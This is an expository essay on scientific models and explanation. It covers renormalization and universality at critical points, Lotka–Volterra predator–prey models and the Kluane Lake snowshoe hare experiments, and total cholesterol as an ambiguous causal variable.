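As late as 1970, physicists had no accepted theory of why such different systems behave alike at the critical point. Rychkov (2025), in *Conformal bootstrap*, describes a conference in Kyiv that year at which Alexander Polyakov defended the idea that matter at a critical point looks the same at every scale. C. N. Yang, a Nobel laureate, replied that he knew of no mathematical reason or physical insight that led conclusively to it. A year later Kenneth Wilson published the renormalization group, a method for finding which features of a system still matter as we view it more coarsely.

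We can carry out one step of the method exactly for a single row of arrows with no outside field. Write *K* for *J*/*kT*, so that a large *K* means a strong coupling or a low temperature. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to a product of factors, one for each pair of neighbours:

e^(*Ks*₁*s*₂) × e^(*Ks*₂*s*₃) × e^(*Ks*₃*s*₄) × …

Arrow 2 appears in only two of these factors. To remove it, add up their product for both of its directions:

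e^(*K*(*s*₁+*s*₃)) + e^(−*K*(*s*₁+*s*₃)) = 2 cosh(*K*(*s*₁ + *s*₃))

If arrows 1 and 3 agree, this equals 2 cosh 2*K*, and if they disagree, it equals 2. So arrow 2 has gone, but it leaves behind a tendency for arrows 1 and 3 to agree, by a factor of cosh 2*K*. A direct coupling of strength *K*′ between them would favour agreement by a factor of e^(2*K*′). The two are the same if e^(2*K*′) = cosh 2*K*, which we can rewrite as

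tanh *K*′ = tanh² *K*

Doing this to every second arrow gives a row with half as many arrows, twice as far apart, and a coupling of *K*′. The remaining arrows behave exactly as they did before.

If *K* starts at 1, repeating the step gives 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.013. For any finite *K* above zero, tanh *K* lies between 0 and 1, so squaring it always makes it smaller. At a coarse enough scale, every such row looks like a set of arrows that do not affect each other. The step leaves *K* unchanged only when *K* is zero or infinite, and an infinite *K* corresponds to absolute zero. The one-dimensional chain therefore has no phase transition at any temperature above absolute zero.

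### Fixed points and irrelevant details

In two or three dimensions, removing arrows creates new couplings between more distant arrows and among groups of them, so physicists have to approximate. In Kadanoff's version, they divide the grid into blocks, replace each block with one arrow that points the way most of its arrows do, shrink the new grid to the old spacing and work out the new couplings. Batterman says that working out the couplings is to some extent an art, and that the choice of averaging rule hardly matters.

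Hot grids again flow towards a state where the arrows do not affect each other, while cold grids flow towards one where all the arrows point the same way. At exactly the critical temperature, a grid's couplings instead settle at values that the step no longer changes, called a fixed point.

Near a fixed point, each step multiplies any small departure from it by a constant factor. In the three-dimensional Ising case, Chang and colleagues' exponents imply that doubling the scale multiplies a departure from the critical temperature by 3.005. Adding a weak coupling between arrows that are not neighbours shifts the critical temperature, but at the new critical temperature, the rest of the change shrinks with each doubling. *Seven- and eight-loop critical exponents of the three-dimensional Ising model* (2026) lists estimates of about 0.81 for the exponent that governs this, so each doubling multiplies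 what remains by 2^(−0.81), or 0.57. After ten doublings, the departure in temperature has grown about 60,000-fold and the departure in the couplings has shrunk to 0.4% of its original size. Physicists call the temperature a relevant variable and the extra coupling an irrelevant one.

The same factors give β, and the calculation does not use the original couplings. Doubling the scale multiplies the magnetization by 1.432 and the distance from the critical temperature by 3.005. A grid 3.005 times as far from its critical temperature must therefore have 1.432 times the magnetization, so β is the power that turns 3.005 into 1.432, which is ln 1.432 / ln 3.005 = 0.326.

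Systems that flow to the same fixed point form a universality class. If their forces have a short range, the class depends on the number of dimensions in which the parts of the system interact and the number of components of the order parameter. Fluids and magnets with one axis belong to the same class because their order parameters, a difference in density and the magnetization, each have one component. In other magnets the atoms can point in any direction, so the order parameter has three components and the exponents are different. Batterman puts superfluid helium, with a measured β of 0.359, in the same class as carbon dioxide, at 0.35. Rodriguez puts it in another class, which is the standard view, because its order parameter has two components, so similar exponents alone do not show that two systems belong to the same class.

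The dimension that matters for critical behaviour can also differ from the apparent one. Saatsi and Reutlinger (2017), in *Taking Reductionism to the Limit*, give the example of a solid magnet made of thin slabs, where atoms in different slabs do not interact. At the critical point, this magnet behaves as a two-dimensional system.

### Does a model explain through what it shares or through what it leaves out?

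Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argued in 2014 that a minimal model, which reduces a system to a caricature, explains a phenomenon because we can show why the details it omits or distorts are irrelevant. This challenged the assumption, held by many philosophers, that a model explains by accurately representing the features responsible. On their view, the explanation requires showing why the phenomenon needs the features that the model and the real systems share, why the other details do not matter, and why such different systems have those features in common.

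The main example is the lattice gas automaton, a model of flowing liquid. Particles move one step at a time on a grid with hexagonal symmetry, each in one of six directions. When particles meet and their momenta cancel, they turn by 60 degrees and move on. With thousands of particles and some averaging, the flow closely resembles that of a real fluid. In a pipe, for instance, the flow is fastest in the middle and its speed falls towards the walls in a parabola, as in real smooth flow. The model shares three features with real fluids: particles affect only those nearby, collisions conserve particles and momentum, and the fluid behaves the same in all directions.

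Batterman and Rice's other example comes from biology. In 1930 Ronald Fisher explained why so many species have about as many males as females. If males are scarce, a newborn male has better mating prospects than a newborn female, so parents with an inherited tendency to have sons get more grandchildren. The tendency spreads until males are no longer scarce. The reverse happens if females are scarce, so the ratio settles at one to one if sons and daughters take the same resources to raise. If a son takes twice as much, the ratio settles at two daughters for each son. The argument ignores almost everything about the animals except the resources needed to raise a son or a daughter.

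One of the three objections Marc Lange published in 2015 is that belonging to the same universality class is a symmetrical relation. If it allows the lattice gas to explain water, it should also allow water to explain the lattice gas, which no scientist would accept. McKenna, in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, answers that Batterman and Rice want to explain why many different fluids and the lattice gas all flow alike, not to explain water by means of the lattice gas. The model is one more instance of the pattern to be explained. This meets the objection, but it means that the model no longer provides the explanation.

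Lange also argues that Batterman and Rice's view turns into the one they reject. If two systems behave alike because both flow to the same fixed point, then flowing to that fixed point is itself a shared feature. Batterman accepts that a good caricature shares the most important features with its subject, but replies that someone still has to show why those features are the important ones, which citing them does not do.

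Lange's remaining objection is that an explanation need not answer every question it raises. We can explain how a fluid flows by citing a symmetry without explaining why the fluid has it. McKenna replies that, without the wider account, the lattice gas's success might be a coincidence, and engineers would not know how far to rely on it. That is a good reason to want the answers before trusting the model, but it does not show that an explanation is incomplete without them. A doctor can correctly explain a rash by an allergy without knowing why the patient has the allergy.

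Povich (2016), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, doubts that the renormalization group answers the three questions. He thinks it shows that certain details are irrelevant but not why. To learn why water has the required symmetry and a liquid crystal does not, a physicist has to study those substances. She would find that the liquid crystal's molecules are often rod-shaped and favour one direction. Povich also suspects a regress, because if we must explain why the systems share their features, it is unclear why we may stop there.

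Povich is right about the symmetry of water. His case is weaker on irrelevant details, and he grants that for the lattice gas the line between showing that they are irrelevant and showing why is blurred. In the row of arrows, we can see why the strength of the coupling stops mattering, because each step squares a number smaller than one. The sex ratio is a better example for him. Batterman and Rice say that a similar procedure would group together the species with equal numbers of males and females, but Povich points out that they do not specify the mathematical method. Fisher's argument seems to explain the ratio without one, through a feature the model shares with real populations, which is that sons and daughters take equal resources to raise.

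Rodriguez helps to settle the dispute by separating two questions: why carbon dioxide has a β of 0.326, and why its universality class exists. Carbon dioxide has this β because it is three-dimensional and its order parameter has one component, and every system with these features has the same β. As Lange says, shared features are enough to explain the value. But this explanation assumes that the universality class exists. To explain why it exists, physicists need the renormalization group, as Batterman says.

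Rodriguez also compares critical points with two simpler cases. The ideal gas model applies to many gases because they are physically alike, since all are made of small moving particles. The simple oscillation model applies to both the pendulum and the electric circuit only because they share an equation. He argues that explanations of critical points combine both kinds of likeness, and that this is why they do not depend on any particular picture of the microscopic parts.

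Morita (2026), in *Universality as Presupposed and Recovered Simplicity*, draws the contrast with the ideal gas differently. The ideal gas law also holds for many substances, so universality alone does not set the critical point apart. But the gas model is simple from the start because its assumptions remove the complications. With the renormalization group, we start with varied, complicated systems and find what is simple about them. By this standard, van der Waals's account of the critical point belongs with the ideal gas, since it too begins with a simplified picture. The distinction matters for whether we can trust a simplified model. With the ideal gas, we needed a better equation to learn that the omissions were harmless, whereas the renormalization group yields the simple description and also shows which omissions are harmless.

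Rice later extended the idea to models that misrepresent nearly everything about their targets. In *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, he proposes that scientists may use such a model to explain a real system if both belong to the same universality class. Physicists can check this for fluids and magnets, but in fields without a method like the renormalization group, researchers still have to show it.

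### What the exponents depend on

Michael Fisher, a physicist who helped to develop the theory (not the biologist whose argument appears above), imagined a computer large enough to solve the exact quantum equations for a material. If it gave the right exponents, he wrote, "one would still have no understanding of why this was the case". In his view, the exact model would not show why the exponents take the values they do, as the crude model does.

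Saatsi and Reutlinger explain what the computer's answer would lack, using Woodward's idea that explanations answer what-if questions. A single exact solution gives the exponents of one material, while the renormalization group also shows how the exponents would differ if the system had another number of dimensions, an order parameter with more components, or forces of a much longer range. They think the real puzzle was why the exponents depend on those few features and no others. Van der Waals's kind of theory already implied that different substances behave alike, but it implied too much similarity, since it gives the same exponents in two dimensions as in three.

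Someone could also discover this by running Fisher's computer for thousands of imaginary materials and comparing the results. That would answer the what-if questions one at a time, but it would not show that small differences between materials shrink with every change of scale. A physicist who knows that they shrink can tell what to expect from a material nobody has simulated.

Saatsi and Reutlinger think this explanation is not causal. They argue that once we fix the laws of statistical physics and the coarse-graining procedure, it is a mathematical fact that two systems belong to the same class, much as it is a mathematical fact that two different pairs of forces add up to the same total. Reutlinger had argued earlier that a coarse-grained description is neither later in time than the original nor an effect of it, because both describe the same fluid.

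Emily Sullivan, who with Khalifa argued that idealizations only offer convenience, disagrees in *Universality caused* (2019). The original energy function describes causes, since it specifies how the parts of the fluid act on one another. Coarse-graining changes only the description, so the new one still describes the same causes in less detail. She contrasts this with a father who cannot share 23 whole strawberries equally among three children. Arithmetic explains why he fails, and the nature of strawberries is irrelevant. Comparing several systems does not make an explanation non-causal either. Golden moles and marsupial moles look alike although they are not closely related, and biologists explain this by the similar habitats that shaped both.

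Sullivan wants to show only that nobody has yet ruled out a causal reading. Asking what an experimenter can change resolves part of the dispute. A physicist can change a magnet's β by making the magnet as a film so thin that it is effectively two-dimensional, which is close to an intervention in Woodward's sense. But nobody can intervene on the fact that irrelevant differences shrink under coarse-graining. The explanation uses both the magnet's dimension and this mathematical fact, so calling it wholly causal or wholly mathematical leaves something out.

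### Does the explanation need an infinite system?

Strictly speaking, no finite piece of matter has a sharp phase transition. In statistical physics, a sample's properties follow from a sum with one smooth term for each possible arrangement of its parts, and a finite sum of smooth terms is smooth. A real magnet's magnetization must therefore round off slightly at the critical temperature, where the idealized theory has a sharp corner.

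Fixed points raise the same difficulty. Each time we double the grid spacing, the correlation length halves when measured in the new spacing. At a fixed point it must stay the same, so it can only be zero or infinite. A grid that flows to the critical fixed point must therefore have patches of unlimited size, which no finite grid has.

Batterman concludes that the infinite idealization is necessary, because physicists cannot locate the fixed points without it. He accepts that the theory of finite collections of molecules correctly describes what fluids are made of, but denies that it can explain their critical behaviour by itself. Margaret Morrison goes further and takes the fixed points as evidence against the view that large-scale behaviour is nothing more than the behaviour of the parts.

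Following his distinction between approximations and idealizations, Norton treats the fixed points as limits of properties and denies that they describe any infinite system. He calls them "mathematical pegs on which to hang limit properties". Tarun Menon and Craig Callender also deny that the explanation requires treating a real fluid as infinite. They say physicists have to consider how infinite systems behave, but can then use the theory of finite-size effects to show why a particular finite sample behaves almost as an infinite one would.

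A rough estimate supports them. The correlation length, measured in atomic spacings, grows approximately as the distance from the critical temperature (as a fraction of *T*c) to the power −0.63. A one-centimetre sample is about 30 million spacings wide. The patches would reach that size only if the temperature were within about a trillionth of the critical value. Farther from the critical temperature, the sample behaves as if it were infinite, apart from small effects at its surface.

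Saatsi and Reutlinger think this still leaves the role of the fixed points unclear. They accept, at least for the sake of argument, that physicists need fixed points, since what the members of a universality class share is that they flow close to the same one. But β depends on the dimension, the order parameter and the range of the forces, which are all properties of finite systems. No one asks what β would be if the fixed point were different while these properties stayed the same. Saatsi and Reutlinger conclude that a fixed point can be an indispensable tool without representing anything in the fluid.

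They admit that someone could still demand an explanation, in terms of molecules alone, of why coarse-graining has these fixed points. They reply that the same demand would cause problems for almost all explanations. For example, the layout of the bridges of Königsberg explains why nobody could cross each of them exactly once in a single walk, but that layout is not a concept in the physics of stone and timber either.

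Earman's test is whether an effect survives without the idealization. The perfectly sharp corner at the critical temperature disappears in a finite sample, but the exponent survives. A centimetre of carbon dioxide follows the 0.326 law as closely as anyone can control its temperature, until the Earth's gravity interferes by making the fluid denser at the bottom of the tube.

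## Predators and prey: from a possible cause to the actual one

Physicists could check the ideal gas against a better equation, and they could use the renormalization group to work out which details of a magnet to ignore. Ecologists have no comparable theory of animal populations. Their best-known model, which Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra devised independently in the 1920s, has one predator species, one prey species and four constants. Probably no real pair of species obeys it. Yet it led Volterra to a surprising result about fishing, and textbooks often use it to explain why hare and lynx numbers rise and fall together in northern Canada.

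### Volterra's result

Let *x* be the number of prey and *y* the number of predators, and let a dash mark a rate of change:

*x*′ = *rx* − *axy*

*y*′ = *bxy* − *my*

The prey multiply at the rate *r* when there are no predators, and the predators die off at the rate *m* when there are no prey. The product *xy* stands for meetings between the two species, which reduce the number of prey (*a*) and let the predators breed (*b*).

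Both numbers stay constant if *x* = *m*/*b* and *y* = *r*/*a*. From any other starting point, they cycle forever. Plentiful prey let the predators multiply until they eat the prey faster than the prey can breed. The predators then starve, the prey recover, and the cycle starts again. The predators always peak after the prey.

Over a whole cycle, the average numbers equal the two balance values. To see why, divide the first equation by *x*:

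*x*′/*x* = *r* − *ay*

The left side is the rate of change of ln *x*. Over a full cycle *x*, and therefore ln *x*, returns to its starting value, so *r* − *ay* must average zero and the average of *y* is *r*/*a*. Dividing the second equation by *y* shows in the same way that the average of *x* is *m*/*b*.

Now suppose that fishing boats remove both species at the same rate, ε. The prey's growth rate falls from *r* to *r* − ε, and the predators' death rate rises from *m* to *m* + ε, so that

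average prey = (*m* + ε)/*b*  and  average predators = (*r* − ε)/*a*

As long as ε is smaller than *r*, fishing leaves more prey and fewer predators. If *r* is 1 per year, *m* is 0.5 and ε is 0.2, the average number of prey rises by 40% and that of predators falls by 20%. Predators need more food to replace those lost to the nets, and prey that multiply more slowly can support fewer predators.

Volterra was trying to solve a puzzle that the zoologist Umberto D'Ancona had brought him. Fishing in the northern Adriatic fell sharply during the First World War, and in those years sharks, rays and similar predators made up a larger share of the catch. D'Ancona's figures for the port of Fiume, now Rijeka in Croatia, were:

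| Year | 1914 | 1915 | 1916 | 1917 | 1918 | 1919 | 1920 | 1921 | 1922 | 1923 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharks, rays and similar fish, % of catch | 11.9 | 21.4 | 22.1 | 21.2 | 36.4 | 27.3 | 16.0 | 15.9 | 14.8 | 10.7 |

The predators' share of the catch rose when fishing fell and dropped back when fishing resumed, as Volterra's result implies. But Räz (2017), in *The Volterra Principle Generalized*, notes that critics disputed the figures on statistical grounds as early as 1927. Even if the figures are sound, they have a simpler explanation. Sharks and rays breed slowly, so heavy fishing would reduce them more than it reduces sardines even if they didn't eat sardines. On Volterra's account, a pause in fishing leaves fewer prey fish in the sea, while on the simpler account it leaves more. D'Ancona's percentages can't show which explanation is right because they give only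 shares of the catch.

Later records from the same waters don't help us choose between the two accounts either. Barausse and colleagues (2014), in *The role of fisheries and the environment in driving the decline of elasmobranchs*, found that landings of skates and catsharks fell steeply between 1945 and 2012, which we would expect on either account.

### Checking a result against other false models

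In 1966 the ecologist Richard Levins argued that no model of a population can be general, realistic and precise at once. A detailed model of one fishery may be realistic and precise but apply nowhere else. Volterra's equations are general and precise but unrealistic. Levins preferred to give up precision, using models that predict only whether a quantity will rise or fall. Volterra's result also works best as a claim about the direction of change.

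A model's result might follow from the biology in the model or from one of its simplifications. To find out which, Levins proposed deriving the result again from several models that share the biology but simplify in different ways. He called a result that appears in all of them a robust theorem, and summed up the idea as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Philosophers call the method robustness analysis.

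Crowding makes a good first test. In Volterra's equations, prey without predators multiply for ever. Suppose instead that their growth slows as they approach a limit *K* set by food or space, so that the first term becomes *rx*(1 − *x*/*K*). With fishing, the balance values are now

*x* = (*m* + ε)/*b*  and  *y* = (*r* − ε − *rx*/*K*)/*a*

With crowding among the prey, fishing still raises the prey and lowers the predators. At the same rates as before, and with a limit of ten times the unfished number of prey, the prey again rise by 40%, and the predators fall by 27% instead of 20%. But any crowding, however slight, makes the swings shrink until both populations settle at the balance point. This small correction therefore keeps Volterra's result about fishing but removes the endless cycle, which textbooks use for hares and lynx.

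In *The Robust Volterra Principle* (2008), Weisberg and Reisman tested the fishing result more widely. They varied the constants, then the assumptions about the animals (crowded prey, or predators that stop eating when full), and finally the kind of model, replacing smooth equations with two simulations in which individual animals live and die partly by chance. They concluded that the result holds in all three tests. Their general version applies to anything that raises the predators' death rate and lowers the prey's birth rate, such as an insecticide that poisons both a pest and the insects that eat it.

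Räz replaced the separate models with one general model, in which he could prove the result. His proof assumes that as the prey become more numerous, each prey animal breeds no faster and each predator eats more. The result can fail if prey breed faster when there are more of them, as may happen in a sparse population where mates are hard to find. It can also fail if large groups of prey defend themselves so well that predators eat less. Weisberg and Reisman had said that the result holds whenever more predators mean fewer prey and more prey mean more predators. Räz shows that this is not enough, because it leaves open how fast the prey breed.

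He also found a gap in the test with predators that can get full. His proof concerns the balance point, but the populations in that model never settle there. They keep cycling, and Volterra's proof that the average over a cycle equals the balance value does not apply, because the predators' intake is not proportional to the number of prey. Someone would have to prove separately that the average shifts in the same direction.

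### Is agreement among false models evidence?

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that robustness analysis cannot confirm anything about real animals. If one of the models is true, whatever they all imply is true, but if all of them are false, their agreement shows only what false models have in common. Levins replied that he had meant the method only to find out how far a result extends, never to replace observation.

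Weisberg went a little further in *Robustness Analysis* (2006), claiming that robust theorems have some confirmation without direct tests because scientists already have good evidence that this kind of mathematics can represent populations. In *Robust!*, Houkes and Vaesen warn that robustness analysis may be of little or no use for judging models. As Räz reports their argument, agreement within a family of models supports a result only as far as the family itself is credible. Jonah Schupbach sees robustness analysis as a way of ruling out rival explanations. For example, once Volterra's result appears in a model with crowding, it can't be explained by the assumption that prey multiply without limit.

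Schupbach's version is the easiest to defend, and it shows that robustness analysis can rule out a result's dependence only on assumptions that somebody has varied. Every model in Weisberg's test has one predator species and one prey species, and none includes the plants that the prey eat. If the missing species matter, all the models will share the error. An experimenter can test whether they matter by changing the food or the predators of a real population.

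### Fences and rabbit chow at Kluane Lake

Snowshoe hares in the northern forests of Canada and Alaska become abundant about every ten years and then almost disappear. Fur traders knew of the cycle about 300 years ago, and the Hudson's Bay Company's records of lynx pelts show that lynx numbers rise and fall a little after hare numbers do.

The two-species equations can easily match this pattern. For small swings, the period of their cycle is 2π/√(*rm*), so rates of *r* = 1 and *m* = 0.4 per year give 9.9 years. But any two rates with the same product give the same period, so the match is weak evidence for the model. The equations do worse on the size of the swings, which in the model depends only on the starting numbers and never changes, but in real populations varies. Krebs's *Snowshoe Hare density estimates* lists spring counts from Kluane Lake in the Yukon, where hares fell from 2.88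 per hectare in 1981 to 0.14 two years later, a factor of about 21. Between 1998 and 2002 they fell from 1.93 to 0.017, a factor of more than 100.

The ecologist Charles Krebs and his colleagues spent decades at Kluane Lake looking for the cause of the hare cycle. *Impact of Food and Predation on the Snowshoe Hare Cycle* (Krebs, Boutin and colleagues, 1995) reports their largest experiment, in which they treated areas of one square kilometre for eight years, long enough to cover a peak and a crash. They spread rabbit chow on some areas all year. They built an electric fence around another that kept out lynx, coyotes and other mammals but let hares through. Another area had both the fence and the food. They also fertilized two blocks of forest to see whether better plant growth would produce more hares, and left other areas alone as controls.

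| Treatment | Hare density at the peak and during the decline, compared with the controls |
|---|---|
| Fertilizer | No increase |
| Fence | × 2 |
| Food | × 3 |
| Fence and food | × 11 |

The fence alone doubled hare density and the food alone tripled it. Together they would have raised it to four times the control density if their effects added, or six times if they multiplied. The measured figure was eleven times, so the effect of food depends on how many predators are present. Krebs and colleagues concluded that the cycle comes from an interaction between plants, hares and predators.

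The Lotka–Volterra equations cannot represent such an interaction because they leave out the plants. Extra food that helps hares breed raises *r*, but the average number of prey is *m*/*b*, which does not depend on *r*. According to the equations, then, extra food should increase the average number of predators but not of hares, whereas at Kluane it tripled the number of hares.

This is a less direct refutation than it seems. The equations describe a closed population in which predators have time to multiply, but hares and lynx could both walk onto the fed areas. Krebs, Boonstra and Boutin explain in *Using experimentation to understand the 10-year snowshoe hare cycle* (2018) that most of the extra hares there were immigrants. The fenced areas weren't closed either. Many hares with radio collars left them and met predators outside, and birds of prey could get in. The team could afford only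 one fence of each kind, so they can't rule out that the fenced areas were simply better places for hares.

### What the later work found

The experiment gives better evidence about the timing of the crash than about the average number of hares. On the areas with only extra food, hares crashed when those on the control areas did. The team had seen the same thing in the previous cycle, when they cut down spruce and aspen trees to give the hares natural food for three winters. On the area with both a fence and extra food, enough hares survived to keep the density at the control areas' peak level well after the other areas had crashed. Predators killed about 95% of the hares that died, and almost none starved.

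So food alone cannot prevent the crash. The hares' litters also begin to shrink two years before the peak and stay small during the decline, which was harder to explain. Ecologists first blamed hunger, but Krebs and colleagues now think the cause is stress from being chased. Hares had the highest levels of stress hormones in summers when predators were most numerous, and stressed mothers had fewer young. Their young were stressed too, which might explain why numbers stay low for two to five years after most of the predators have gone. But the evidence that mothers pass on stress comes from the litters of only eight females, and nobody has yet shown that the young still have high stress levels when they breed.

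By 2018 the team was calling predation the key mechanism, a change of emphasis from their three-level account of 1995. The newer view makes the eleven-fold figure harder to explain, and they say it puzzles them, because they found no sign that hares on the control areas lacked winter food.

The two-species explanation is therefore partly right. Predation drives the crash, with a delay, as Lotka and Volterra supposed. But the predators include coyotes, goshawks and great horned owls as well as lynx, and hares also cycle on Anticosti Island in eastern Canada, where there are no lynx. If the stress hypothesis is right, predators also reduce the number of hares by frightening them, an effect the equations don't include.

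Ecologists still disagree about how much mathematical models helped. Peter Turchin criticized the Kluane team for experimenting without one, arguing that small changes in a rate can change the whole pattern in a system with such feedbacks. In 2001, Aaron King and William Schaffer built a model with plants, hares and predators. It reproduced the length and size of the cycles and the results of the Kluane treatments. In the model, food shortage stops the increase and predation causes the crash. Critics replied that a model with so many adjustable constants could fit almost anything. Krebs and colleagues add that the model ties breeding to food and leaves out fear of predators, and that most models of population cycles have been of little use in designing experiments.

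### Possible and actual explanations

Philosophers call the original equations' account of the hares a how-possibly explanation, which describes one way something could happen without showing that it did happen that way. A how-actually explanation gives the real causes. Räz describes Volterra's explanation of the Adriatic catches as how-possibly too.

A how-possibly explanation can still teach us something true. Early ecologists wondered whether sunspots drove the hare cycle, and the equations show that hunting and breeding could produce a regular cycle without an outside rhythm. The economist Thomas Schelling made a similar point about segregated cities. In his model, people of two colours live on a grid and move only if fewer than about 30% of their neighbours share their colour. The grid soon divides into separate areas, so segregation can arise among people who would be content in a mixed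 neighbourhood. The model does not show that Chicago became segregated in this way, or that racism played no part there.

Bobadilla Rodríguez (2020), in *Simulating Earthquakes*, adds a middle category of how-plausibly explanations. Volterra's explanation of the catches probably belongs there, because its main result holds under several changes of assumption but the data do not rule out the simpler explanation. Moving it beyond that category would require knowing whether the prey fish in the Adriatic became scarcer during the war.

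Toy models are very simple and highly idealized. In *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016) think that whether such a model gives an actual explanation or only a possible one depends on whether it is a model of a well-confirmed theory. They call models of such theories embedded and the others autonomous. The ideal gas model is embedded in statistical mechanics, which physicists can use to work out when the model's false assumptions are safe, so it can explain how real gases actually behave. The Lotka–Volterra and Schelling models are autonomous.

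Without a theory, the usual defences of false assumptions face problems. Michael Strevens argues that a false assumption marks a factor as irrelevant, but this defence fails for the hares because the equations leave out food, which turned out to matter. Another defence is that a model correctly describes what a system would do if nothing else interfered. Perhaps lynx and hares would cycle as the equations predict in a world without owls, winters or hunger. But unlike physicists, who have a rule for adding forces in mechanics, ecologists have no rule for combining the effects of lynx with those of owls, hunger and fear.

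De Regt and Dieks give little weight to models that are easy to follow but poorly supported, since astrology is easy to follow too. Reutlinger and colleagues reply that how-possibly understanding has proper uses, such as showing that something is possible, teaching students a method, or giving researchers a first version to improve. So the same equations can give a student real understanding of how predation could cause a cycle, but little understanding of why the hares near Kluane Lake died in 1991.

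Reutlinger and colleagues claim only that some autonomous models show no more than how a phenomenon could possibly arise, and the hare research suggests one way to find the actual cause. The Kluane team had no general theory of populations to tell them which factors to leave out, so they fenced the forest and fed the hares. This gave them evidence about causes, but it supports a different explanation from the Lotka–Volterra one. Volterra's result about fishing may still be a true insight from an inaccurate model, of the kind Rice (2016) defends in *Factive Scientific Understanding Without Accurate Representation*. But the equations also imply that feeding hares benefits only the lynx, which was false on at least one square kilometre of the Yukon.

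## Total cholesterol: when a summary variable counts as a cause

The Lotka–Volterra equations represent all predators with one number. The fence at Kluane Lake reduced that number by keeping out lynx and coyotes but not owls or goshawks, and removing the birds instead might have affected the hares differently. Other models that add unlike things together have the same weakness. Their summary variables can have a clear value but no clear effect, because people can change them in several ways. The standard example is total cholesterol.

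Cholesterol is a fatty substance that travels through the blood in several kinds of particle. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) adds to the deposits that clog arteries. High-density lipoprotein (HDL) helps to clear cholesterol from the arteries, and people with more of it tend to have fewer heart attacks. Total cholesterol is the sum of the cholesterol in these two and in a third kind, very-low-density lipoprotein.

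Doctors once thought that total cholesterol was what mattered for the heart. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein et al., 2017) describes how researchers tested this by giving patients diets that raised or lowered it. Higher total cholesterol led to more heart disease in some experiments and less in others. These results need not conflict, since one diet may raise mainly LDL and another mainly HDL.

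### One total, two risks

Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, turned this history into a small model with invented probabilities:

| LDL | HDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.1 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

Suppose a doctor sets a patient's total cholesterol to medium. The patient's risk of heart disease is then 0.1 or 0.8, depending on how the doctor did it. The overall risk in the imaginary population, where 40% of people have high LDL and 20% have high HDL, is 0.48, so the same instruction could help or harm. A survey would find heart disease in 61% of people whose total happens to be medium. That matches neither 0.1 nor 0.8, so the doctor could not use it to predict the effect of changing a patient's total.

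Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. They point out that a randomized trial would hide the problem, because it would measure the effect of only the diet or drug that the researchers chose, and the results would not show that another diet could reverse that effect. They think the most informative answer without further information is the whole range of possible effects.

An intervention should act on one variable alone, but total cholesterol is a sum, so nobody can raise it without changing at least one of its parts. In *Causal Models with Constraints*, a 2023 paper on variables tied together by definition, setting the total to a higher value produces a contradiction unless the modeller also overrides the equation for at least one kind of cholesterol, and the instruction to raise the total doesn't specify which kind.

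### Does HDL itself protect?

The usual version of the example assumes that HDL protects the heart, but the evidence for this has weakened. If HDL does protect the heart, drugs that raise HDL cholesterol should prevent heart attacks. *Dynamics of HDL-Cholesterol Following a Post-Myocardial Infarction Cardiac Rehabilitation Program* describes two large trials of niacin, a vitamin that raises HDL cholesterol, and neither found a significant benefit. One had 3,414 patients, whose HDL cholesterol rose by 25% and LDL cholesterol fell by 12%. The other had 25,673 adults.

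Wang and Zhang (2026), in *HDL and cardiovascular disease*, report similar failures for CETP inhibitors, which block a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL. One of these drugs, anacetrapib, did reduce heart disease slightly, but *Achieving More Optimal Lipid Control with Non-Statin Lipid Lowering Therapy* attributes that benefit to a fall in non-HDL cholesterol.

Genes offer another test, because people inherit variants that raise or lower their HDL cholesterol more or less at random, much as a trial assigns treatments. *CANHEART* reports one such study. In ordinary observational data, a rise of one standard deviation in HDL cholesterol went with 38% lower odds of a heart attack. The same rise due to inherited variants went with 7% lower odds, with an uncertainty range from 32% lower to 26% higher. An inherited rise of one standard deviation in LDL cholesterol roughly doubled the odds.

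Some genetic evidence does link higher HDL cholesterol to less heart disease. People with a certain variant of the gene *LIPG* have high HDL cholesterol, and in an early study of about 21,000 patients with heart disease the variant seemed to make no difference. *Lipid and metabolic syndrome traits in coronary artery disease*, which included nearly 123,000 patients, found that the variant was associated with 10% lower odds of the disease. But according to *Endothelial lipase mediates efficient lipolysis of triglyceride-rich lipoproteins*, the variant also raises other fats in the blood, so it does not change HDL alone.

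HDL cholesterol is itself a summary, since it measures how much cholesterol HDL particles carry, not how well they work. Wang and Zhang note that HDL does protect blood vessels in laboratory studies. The AEGIS-II trial, the subject of *Quo Vadis after AEGIS*, tested a treatment meant to improve one of the particles' functions, drawing cholesterol out of cells. Among 18,219 people who had recently had a heart attack, 4.8% of the treated patients and 5.2% of the others had another major event, a difference that could be due to chance.

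So raising HDL cholesterol probably does little for the heart. Raising LDL cholesterol is harmful, though, so the effect of a rise in total cholesterol still depends on which type increases.

### Intervene first or summarize first

An invented formula shows when the total could still be useful. Let

risk = 10 + 2·LDL − HDL

in arbitrary units, with HDL as protective as the older view supposed. If a diet adds one unit of cholesterol and a share *p* of it is LDL, the risk changes by 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1:

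| Share of LDL in the added unit | 0% | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in risk | −1 | +0.5 | +1.1 | +1.4 | +1.7 | +2 |

Now suppose doctors prescribe only diets in which LDL makes up 70 to 90% of the added cholesterol. A simple model could then treat each extra unit of total cholesterol as adding 1.4 to the risk.

To test the simple model, take a patient with 3 units of LDL and 2 of HDL, and therefore a total of 5 and a risk of 14. A diet adds one unit that is 90% LDL. We can work out the result by two routes:

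- Intervene, then summarize. The diet takes LDL to 3.9 and HDL to 2.1. The detailed formula gives a risk of 15.7, and adding up the parts gives a total of 6.
- Summarize, then intervene. The patient starts with a total of 5 and a risk of 14. Raising the total to 6 in the simple model gives a risk of 15.4.

The routes agree on the total but differ by 0.3 on the risk. For a diet with exactly 80% LDL, they agree on both.

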